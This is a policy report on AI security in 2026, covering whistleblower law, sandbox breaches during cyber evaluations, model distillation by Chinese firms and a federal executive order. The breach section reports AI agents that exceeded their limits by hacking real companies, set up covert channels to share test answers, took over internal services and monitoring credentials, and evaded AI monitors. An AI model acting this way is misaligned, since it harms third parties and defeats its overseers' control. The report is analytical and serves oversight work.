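SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, and legislators removed contractors from an earlier draft. Unless the employee is reporting a violation of SB 53 itself, the danger must be catastrophic. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or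 $1 billion in damage. Had the law been in force, an xAI engineer who told the attorney general about the Grok prompt would probably not have met that threshold.

SB 53 doesn't include outside evaluators or journalists among the people employees may report to. So even if Korbak and Balesni are right about the facts, the law doesn't clearly protect what they told METR or Greenblatt. It would protect warnings they gave their own managers about catastrophic risks, but they would have to show that those warnings contributed to the dismissals, which is difficult when the company won't give its reasons in writing.

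A report is also useful only if its recipient understands it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* points out that the attorney general's staff would have to judge, for example, whether a model had escaped its developer's control. The office has said it is hiring an AI expert.

Federal law has no equivalent for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, prefer the proposed federal wording because it covers dangers short of catastrophe. They have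 a good argument, since federal employees have worked under a similar standard for decades.

### Protecting secrets without silencing staff

A company can start by defining its secrets narrowly, so that they include the design of a new model but usually not the fact that the model got past a safety monitor. An employee can at least describe that problem without explaining how the model works. A rule that makes everything about a model confidential protects the design no better and gives managers an excuse to punish anyone who complains.

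Astra shows the limits of this approach. If a secret design makes a model's reasoning harder to read, nobody can explain the danger without revealing some of the design. The employee needs someone who is allowed to hear all the details, such as an independent director, a government office with secure systems or an outside evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The company should choose these people before a dispute begins, and employees should be able to reach them without a manager's permission.

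Evaluators also need an official channel for their daily work with staff. If METR and OpenAI's researchers had exchanged all their messages on a system that kept copies, OpenAI could have checked whether anyone had sent a model design, and a researcher who hadn't could have proved it without unlocking a personal phone. Anonymous reports should go through a separate system that the security team can't search, or few people will use it.

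Separation of duties is useful for dismissals too. When a company suspects a safety researcher of a leak, the security team can collect the evidence, but someone outside both that team and the researcher's management should decide whether it justifies dismissal. The researcher should get the reasons in writing and a chance to answer. If the evidence is too sensitive to show the researcher, an independent director could examine it.

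These protections would cover only what an employee tells the approved recipients, so filing a safety report wouldn't excuse a spy who also sent the design to a foreign company. The more serious security problem is that the attorney general's office or an evaluator would hold sensitive information that hackers will want. Staff can limit this risk by reporting the danger first and supplying technical details only when the recipient has a secure way to receive them.

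## The 2026 test-environment breaches and the federal guidance that followed

Before releasing a model, a developer tests how well it can hack. The developer runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switches off many of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the most the model can do. It then relies on the isolation to keep the model away from other people's systems. In 2026 the isolation failed in tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the models broke into real organizations, with no thief or dishonest employee involved.

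### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The worst case was at OpenAI. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

The test consisted of 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had turned a shared internal service into a message board. Of the exercises they discussed there, 93 percent were among those 198. Thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Some agents refused to join in once they saw what the others were doing, but the rest continued.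 Many of those that continued already had answers that would have passed, but they had misjudged how OpenAI would grade the test.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. OpenAI (2026) also found that they had used four accounts on other services. The company had several earlier chances to stop them, according to OpenAI's technical report:

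| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed the message board and unauthorized internet access | The leaders who later handled the incident did not learn how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| July 4–5 | The shared service failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Rebuilt the service and restarted hacking tests on July 7 |
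| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had stopped an intrusion | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity in its own systems | Began stopping the test and traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents on July 20 |

By July 23, OpenAI staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, but on July 29 they shut down another version that was still running.

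OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that its models' behavior and its own safeguards had both failed. It had software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from the incident.

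### One testing company, three developers

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to review its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on July 23, covered 141,006 test runs, and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic notified the three affected organizations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The two organizations it had reached had not noticed the incidents.

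The security-testing company Irregular had built all of these tests. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access. In fact it did, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. The models behaved differently once they were online:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and kept going after recognizing that the company was real. It reached a database with several hundred rows of company data.
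- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, where it was available for about an hour. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a login from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the test from earlier points, the model mostly carried on, so the company thinks it may have been lucky.

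In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised this view in September, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. But when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. It deserves credit for publishing the correction, which also shows that a developer's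 first account of its own incident can be too favorable.

Much less is public about the other two developers. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reports that Meta learned of its incident from Irregular. Meta confirmed the incident in early August after a press report. The model reportedly got into an unidentified company's systems and altered them. Irregular called it the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, a Reuters report carried by The Star, 2026).

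Google's incident happened in May, but the company confirmed it only in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. In another test that Irregular ran, Gemini models entered three companies' systems, reportedly without retrieving any information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). Google, like Meta, attributed the breach to its testing partner's configuration.

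Closing the open connection would not have prevented every incident. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

### The controls that failed

Nobody at Irregular made sure that the supposedly sealed tests were cut off from the internet. A technician could have checked by trying to reach an outside website from inside the test. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this effort overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". OpenAI's tests had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach an internal service that had one.

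Monitoring was also weakest where the models had the fewest safeguards. OpenAI monitored most of its staff's coding agents but not these tests, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. At OpenAI, the agents being tested obtained credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. An independent monitor needs its own accounts and machines that nothing inside the test can reach.

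The June 27 alert is the best example of unclear authority. Responders had correctly worked out that agents were using the message board and moving through the network, but the test continued, and two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI has since written a rule that responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of its most severe alerts is false. The June alert was real, so under this rule the test should have stopped if OpenAI had classed it as one of the most severe. OpenAI is also specifying who can stop a test and who must approve restarting it.

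### The October 2026 guidance

In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's center published joint guidance on testing frontier models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the government's most detailed advice on securing sandboxes. In May, CISA (2026) and allied agencies had released a document for organizations that adopt AI agents.

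The agencies recommend controls on the model, the software that lets it act, the machine it runs on and the surrounding network, so that each layer can block unauthorized internet access or detect unusual behavior. They also advise testers to search their systems for hidden messages between agents and for anything an agent has left behind to regain access later. This advice closely fits the OpenAI case, in which rebuilding the shared service removed the agents' message board, but they had a new one within days.

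The agencies also warn developers not to rely only on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test. This advice will be hard to follow. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring and restraint because there is too much data for people to read. At one minute per record, a person would need about 4,000 years of full-time work to review the 481 million records Anthropic searched.

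But a simple program can monitor tests instead of a person or an AI model. A sealed test should send out almost nothing except requests to the model itself, so the program can raise an alarm about any other traffic, however many tests are running. The model's arguments also don't affect such a program. When Anthropic tried new AI monitors on its incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation.

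Simple alarms work less well when a test needs internet access or a shared service with its own connection, because ordinary traffic can hide an attack. In those cases developers still need AI monitors to sort through the activity, people to investigate the most serious alerts, and strict limits on what the test can reach.

The guidance calls for shutdown policies that specify in advance when to take a model or a test offline. It also calls for executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. Their involvement is more useful for restarts, which can wait for a meeting, than for pauses, because an agent could do a lot of damage while on-call staff found and briefed an executive. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, when the leaders handling the incident did not understand the message board, and agents were back on the internet within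 about a day.

An executive's approval doesn't guarantee a careful decision, since OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed staff warnings about monitoring before the incident. A company could reduce this risk by recording what the executive knew before approving a restart and sending that record to independent directors.

### Outside auditors and adoption

The agencies want developers to let independent auditors assess their controls and monitoring. The outside review of the OpenAI incident was narrower. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report spending six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. Two of them worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Their review covered June 26 to July 13, which leaves out the warning signs in May and the agents' takeover of part of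 OpenAI's research systems on July 19. OpenAI could also redact the report, although the reviewers said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Johnson notes that critics want developers to use established cybersecurity firms rather than a few small research groups. Developers need both kinds of expertise. A security firm can check a network for openings, while METR's researchers are better placed to explain why an agent looked for one. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings. Anthropic has given METR broader terms, which include an initial eight weeks, access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for staff to share confidential information. But these investigations examine past failures, and an audit of a test environment would have to take place before the test and include an attempt to get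 out.

The October guidance is voluntary, and no developer is known to have adopted all of it. It came after the incidents, and about seven weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic had announced many of the same measures. It may be most useful to companies that have not had a public incident and to customers who want to know what to ask a testing company.

Anthropic's rules for outside testers probably have more force. It asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and a tester that refuses risks losing access. Testers should verify before every test that the sandbox has no internet connection, confirm that the exercise has a solution, and state which systems are off limits. They should monitor the test as it runs and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

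Even full adoption would leave some risk. Axios reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI and Anthropic are also training their models to stop when a task is impossible or leads them outside its limits. But Anthropic's newer models still took harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated repeats of the Mythos 5 scenario, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

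### Proposals for a federal investigator

Several members of Congress want more than voluntary guidance. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents. A House bill announced on July 23 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

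Two other proposals would create investigative bodies. Senator Ed Markey's bill would set up a federal board to examine AI-driven attacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, 2026). In November, a bipartisan group proposed a review board for both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026).

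The parties still disagree about whether new laws are necessary. At a House hearing on December 2, Democrats signaled that they would investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws (Johnson, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026). Existing hacking laws don't fit these incidents well, because they generally require an intentional break-in, and no employee told the models to attack a real company. These laws also serve to punish offenders rather than to find out what went wrong.

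The Irregular cases are the best argument for an investigator. The same testing company was involved in incidents at three developers, which disclosed them separately over about seven weeks. Google's incident in May came before some of the others, so an early investigation could have warned the rest of the industry if someone had noticed the breach and been required to report it. A federal board could also compare the accounts of the developer, the tester and the victim, whereas a reviewer invited by the developer depends on it for access.

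An investigator would need the power to demand records. The Department of Homeland Security's Cyber Safety Review Board, which studied major hacks from 2022 until the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, could not force companies to hand over evidence. A new board without that power would learn only what the companies chose to tell it about incidents like Google's and Meta's.

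## Copying models through their public interfaces, and the joint federal warning

Even if a developer seals its test environments and vets all its staff, it still has to send its models' answers to customers, and a competitor can use those answers to train its own model. This technique is called distillation. The model that produces the answers is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student.

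### How distillation works

The copier sends the teacher a large number of prompts through its public interface and saves the answers. It then adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more probable. In mathematical terms, training raises the sum

log p(answer 1 | prompt 1) + log p(answer 2 | prompt 2) + …

where p is the probability that the student gives to an answer after reading the prompt. With enough pairs, the student starts to answer new prompts of the same kind as the teacher would.

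Developers routinely train smaller models on the answers of their own larger ones. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April. A developer can see the probability its larger model assigned to every possible next word. An outside customer usually sees only the chosen word, and so needs more answers to learn the same amount.

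The copier can also have the student write several answers to a problem, use the teacher to grade them against a list of criteria, and train the student to write more answers like those with high grades. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Anthropic's model Claude in this way.

Distillation gives the copier some of the teacher model's abilities for much less than it would cost to develop them, but it doesn't give the copier the teacher's weights. The student model improves mainly in the areas the copier asked about, and the copier still needs chips, engineers and a good model of its own. The copier can't reach models that the developer keeps to itself, though a thief inside the developer's network might be able to. The developer can also cut off a copier it has identified, but it can't take back the answers it has already sent.

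Illicitly distilled models probably won't keep the original models' safeguards. Anthropic argues that they are unlikely to refuse dangerous requests as the originals do. Someone copying a model has little reason to collect its refusals as training data, and if they publish the copy, anyone can use it.

Even a perfectly guarded data center doesn't prevent this kind of copying, because the company sells the answers being copied. RAND's sealed device for SL5 would keep the weights inside but still let answers out. Egress limits don't help much either. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. If each answer had 1,000 tokens of about four bytes, they would total roughly 600 gigabytes, or an average of 0.6 megabits per second over the three months. A popular model's ordinary traffic is far larger, so the copying would not stand out by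 volume.

### What the developers reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports the much larger figures that Anthropic gave for Alibaba in September.

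| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, control of a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | Step-by-step reasoning |

Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of the company's senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

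The September figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers many kinds of misuse. Only one of its cases, a distillation campaign, involved the company's most capable model classes, Fable and Mythos. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarizes the methods, which included using stolen credit cards and access keys. Some companies also secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude.

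OpenAI had told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees wrote code to access American models, according to Just Security. On September 30, OpenAI disclosed another campaign, which began in early July and targeted its models' protected reasoning, the working notes that customers don't see. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the notes, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence.

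These numbers show how much the companies collected, but not how much it helped them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are tiny next to the trillions of words in a model's basic training. But they could matter a lot in the later stages, since DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model describes fine-tuning on only about 800,000 examples. Anthropic can see the questions a competitor asks, but usually not what it does with the answers. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and uses distillation to explain why Chinese models have improved despite those limits.

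### The September advisory

The White House made the same accusation in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote in a memo that campaigns based mainly in China used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection, according to ASIS International. On September 8 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

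The agencies allege that, since at least late 2024, the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok over millions of exchanges. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They say Moonshot used 18 models and that data from Claude Fable 5 went into its Kimi K3. They say MiniMax also used Anthropic's coding tool for its own software development and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

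Some of the warning's details are hard to accept as written. The agencies list models they say DeepSeek copied "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating its models, so the accusation may be right and the dates wrong. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download and build on. The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. The general accusation is better supported, because Anthropic and OpenAI each reported similar campaigns based on their own records.

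The agencies recommend that developers immediately look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers, and share what they find with other developers, cloud companies and the services that resell access to many models.

The most prominent replies came from the Chinese government rather than the six companies. Its foreign ministry called the advisory unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. The Chinese embassy had dismissed the April memo as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

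### Theft or ordinary competition

The commerce ministry mainly argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere, including American ones, use, so calling it an attack is a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). American experts and officials agree that the technique itself is neutral. Toner testified that distillation is not inherently nefarious and that academics routinely use it on the big companies' models. The agencies also call it legitimate and object to how these six companies have used it.

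American developers are also in an awkward position when they object to copying. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that artists, authors and media organizations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission. A novelist might reasonably ask why a company may train on her books without permission if competitors may not train on its chatbot's output.

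"Theft" is a poor description of training a model on another model's answers. The developer still has its model, and the copier has often paid for the answers. American copyright law doesn't protect text without a human author, and an answer available to any customer is hardly a trade secret. The developer's main remaining claim is breach of its terms of use, which an American company would struggle to enforce in China. The trade secret claim is stronger for protected reasoning, because the developer deliberately kept it secret.

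Using false identities and stolen credit cards is wrong whatever one thinks of distillation. If a Chinese company can copy a model's hacking skills without its safeguards, the result is equally dangerous whether or not a court would call the copying theft. But developers also have a commercial reason to stop rivals from learning from their models, and the government should be careful not to protect them from competition in the name of security.

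### Defenses and what they cost customers

A developer can check who its customers are. Anthropic has tightened verification for students, security researchers and startups, because copiers most often set up fraudulent accounts through those programs. These customers tend to have the least paperwork and money, so stricter checks may turn away some of the people the programs were meant for. When a developer bans an account, the reseller replaces it. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

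Looking for linked accounts is more useful than examining single requests. One request for a careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts do not. Linked accounts may share a payment method, take turns sending requests or switch models at the same moment. The agencies also suggest looking at new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. Honest customers can show some of these signs too. A university may pay for 500 students with one card, and a company testing a new product may send the same prompt thousands of times.

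Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can make, have a similar problem. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds. A cap of 200 a day would have forced Alibaba to use about 15,000 accounts, which is within the reach of the largest known reseller. The same cap would also cut off a programmer whose coding agent makes several hundred requests in an afternoon.

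Developers can also withhold a model's detailed reasoning and show a summary instead. The detailed reasoning is valuable to someone copying the model because a new model trained on it learns how to work through a problem. But customers use it too, for example to find where a calculation went wrong, and outside safety researchers want to know how a model reached a decision. DeepSeek got around the restriction by asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and the campaign OpenAI disclosed targeted the hidden reasoning itself.

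The most contentious defense is to give suspected copiers worse answers without telling them. SecureWorld reports that the agencies suggest answering in less depth, using different but correct lines of reasoning, and changing the style. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but not suspected copiers, who would switch to another account if they knew. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) says the recommendation applies to requests that a developer identifies as malicious with high confidence.

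That confidence is hard to reach when nearly all customers are honest. Suppose 20,000 of a developer's 10 million accounts belong to copiers. A detector that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of honest accounts would flag 19,000 copiers and about 50,000 honest customers. Honest customers could complain if they were banned, but if the developer quietly gives them worse answers, they may never find out why their results are poor. The copiers may well notice, because according to the agencies they test answers for signs of such countermeasures. A developer should therefore have a person review an account before altering its answers, and later check how many of the affected accounts were honest.

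In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that copiers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. This is a large improvement, but the range is wide. A 90 percent cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still leave 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic counted in the three February campaigns combined, while a 99 percent cut would leave 1.5 million.

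Those copying a model can also buy other people's conversations with it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct attacks. The original customer asked real questions, so nothing about the traffic looks unusual. The developer would have to find out which services are selling transcripts, and those services' customers may not know that their conversations are being sold.

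### Why developers need one another's evidence

Copiers spread their requests over several developers, cloud platforms and resellers. Suppose a reseller opens 3,000 accounts and divides them equally among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each developer sees only a third of them. When requests come through a cloud company, that company may know who is paying while the developer sees only the prompts. Some resellers remove identifying data before passing requests on. When Anthropic bans a group of accounts, the payment card used for them may still work at OpenAI.

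The companies can fix part of this by sharing indicators, such as network addresses, payment details and repeated prompt templates, without exchanging customers' conversations. If Anthropic shares the address range used by a group it has banned, OpenAI can search its own records for that range and may find accounts that looked harmless individually. Anthropic already shares indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and evidence from industry partners helped it identify some of the companies behind the February campaigns.

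Government agencies can provide information that no company has, such as intelligence about who owns a reseller. The White House promised in April to share information about the campaigns and help companies coordinate, according to PC Gamer. SecureWorld complained that the September advisory did not specify who would organize the sharing between companies or what legal protection they would get. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already set up a channel for sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Fudan University (2026). It is still unclear what legal protection companies would get.

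Sharing reports of copying can also spread mistakes. If Anthropic wrongly reports that a startup is copying its models and the other developers ban it automatically, the startup loses access to most of the best models on the same day. Developers can reduce this risk by sharing the evidence along with the name, and by each deciding for itself whether to ban the startup.

### Antitrust law and the Latta amendment

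American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers that meet to discuss who is copying their models might also discuss prices or release dates. If they jointly refuse to serve a suspected copier, that company could sue them for an illegal boycott. A company that wins an antitrust lawsuit can collect three times its losses. The legal risk is greater with distillation than with ordinary hacking, because the suspected copier is usually a competitor of the companies sharing the evidence.

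In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told companies that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. A 2015 law created an antitrust exemption for such sharing. But someone copying a model often logs in with a working account and pays for the outputs, so a cautious lawyer might doubt that either the guidance or the law covers sharing information about distillation.

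In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed an amendment to the 2027 defense bill that would let companies exchange information and assistance about listed AI security risks (Latta, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The list includes theft of weights and automated querying designed to distill a model, if the copying benefits a "covered nation" such as China or could lead to serious dangers such as weapons or attacks on infrastructure. An American startup that distilled a model to build a cheaper customer-service chatbot would normally fall outside the list.

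Companies would have to use the information almost exclusively for security and have controls to prevent other uses. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith. The exemption for sharing information would not allow price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts. Developers could therefore share evidence about a reseller, but would be wise to decide separately whether to ban it.

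A second part of the amendment would go much further by letting developers agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI models to reduce the same risks, if they first notified the attorney general and the FTC. The notices would not be public, and the explicit ban on price-fixing and boycotts covers only information sharing. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement made in bad faith. But an agreement to hold back products can raise prices and protect the companies that are ahead, so it needs closer scrutiny than an exchange of network addresses.

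Filing an amendment with the House Rules Committee doesn't guarantee a vote, and the debate over creating an exemption continued into the autumn. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The Associated Press reported both positions in September, in an article about a lawsuit by chatbot subscribers who alleged that the developers had agreed to slow AI development.

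Guidance from regulators would probably be enough for distillation, without a new exemption. Pooling indicators is close to what regulators approved in 2014, and they could extend that guidance to distillation without waiting for Congress. A group of developers can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Neither step would prevent a private lawsuit, but Latta's exemption wouldn't either, since companies would have to invoke it as a defense in court. Amodei's case for a waiver is stronger if the talks include slowing down development. That would be an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce, and a regulator's guidance would give them much less protection if a customer sued.

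## The June 2026 executive order and the NSA's work with developers

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary process for developers to let the government examine unreleased models, with the NSA in the main role. Foreign spies want these models, so letting the government examine them is a bigger step than sharing a reseller's network address with a competitor, which gives away very little.

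Trump had postponed the signing in May. Earlier drafts would have given the government 90 days with a model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), but the signed version allows up to 30 days.

### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains most of what concerns developers. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to test how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides whether a model does well enough to be a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA and the White House's cyber and science advisers, among others. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning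 which tests it passed.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company can use it to ask whether a model in development counts as covered. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". These are outside organizations, chosen jointly by the company and the government, that get the model early to strengthen their defenses.

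For example, if a developer planned to give a group of banks access on September 1, the government could start testing on August 2. The order sets no waiting period before public release, which might come months later. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) still advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. If a company sells a new model to everyone at once, with no trusted-partner stage, the order doesn't make clear when the government's access would begin.

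The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider-risk rules could limit which officials may work with the model, and limits on use could stop an agency from using it in its own operations. But under Section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. If an official leaked a model, the developer couldn't sue under the order, so it should get these protections in a signed agreement before giving anyone access.

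Section 3 also states that none of this authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model, so an agency can't cite the section to block a release. Congress could still create a license, and agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws.

### How much it does for the companies' own security

The order's opening section lists protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" as a policy goal. The instructions that follow cover the government's own networks, critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks, testing models, and prosecuting criminals who use AI to break into computers. None directs an agency to help a developer guard its weights, vet its staff or detect an intruder.

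The order gives developers some indirect help. It created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. AI companies run much of the same software as everyone else, so some of those fixes will also close routes into their networks. The order also expands hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the U.S. Tech Force, a federal recruitment program. Washington Technology reported that the program had brought in only 10 employees by the time Trump signed the order.

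The designation could be more useful to security than it is now. If the NSA tells a company that its model is covered, the company knows that the model is worth stealing, perhaps with more certainty than its own tests can provide. But the order does not require better protection for covered models, so a developer could keep one at SL2. Within a voluntary framework, the government could offer every company with a covered model a classified briefing on who is likely to try to steal it, or a test of the company's defenses by NSA specialists.

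Some of the models most worth stealing may never reach the 30-day stage, because the government's access is tied to a planned release. In August, for example, Anthropic had no current plans to release the strongest model in its risk report. A company may ask the NSA to assess a model it doesn't plan to release, but it has less reason to do so.

The benchmarks also measure only cyber abilities. A model that was excellent at speeding up AI research but mediocre at hacking would not count as covered, even though a rival state would badly want it.

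When the order came out, Rosen and O'Brien described it in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* as a framework to strengthen the security of frontier AI. In December, Rosen judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully at SL3. Six months is a short time to rebuild a company's security, so this doesn't show that the order failed, but the order left that work to the companies.

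### The unpublished framework and the earlier agreements

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the benchmarking process and the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, when CBS News reported on it.

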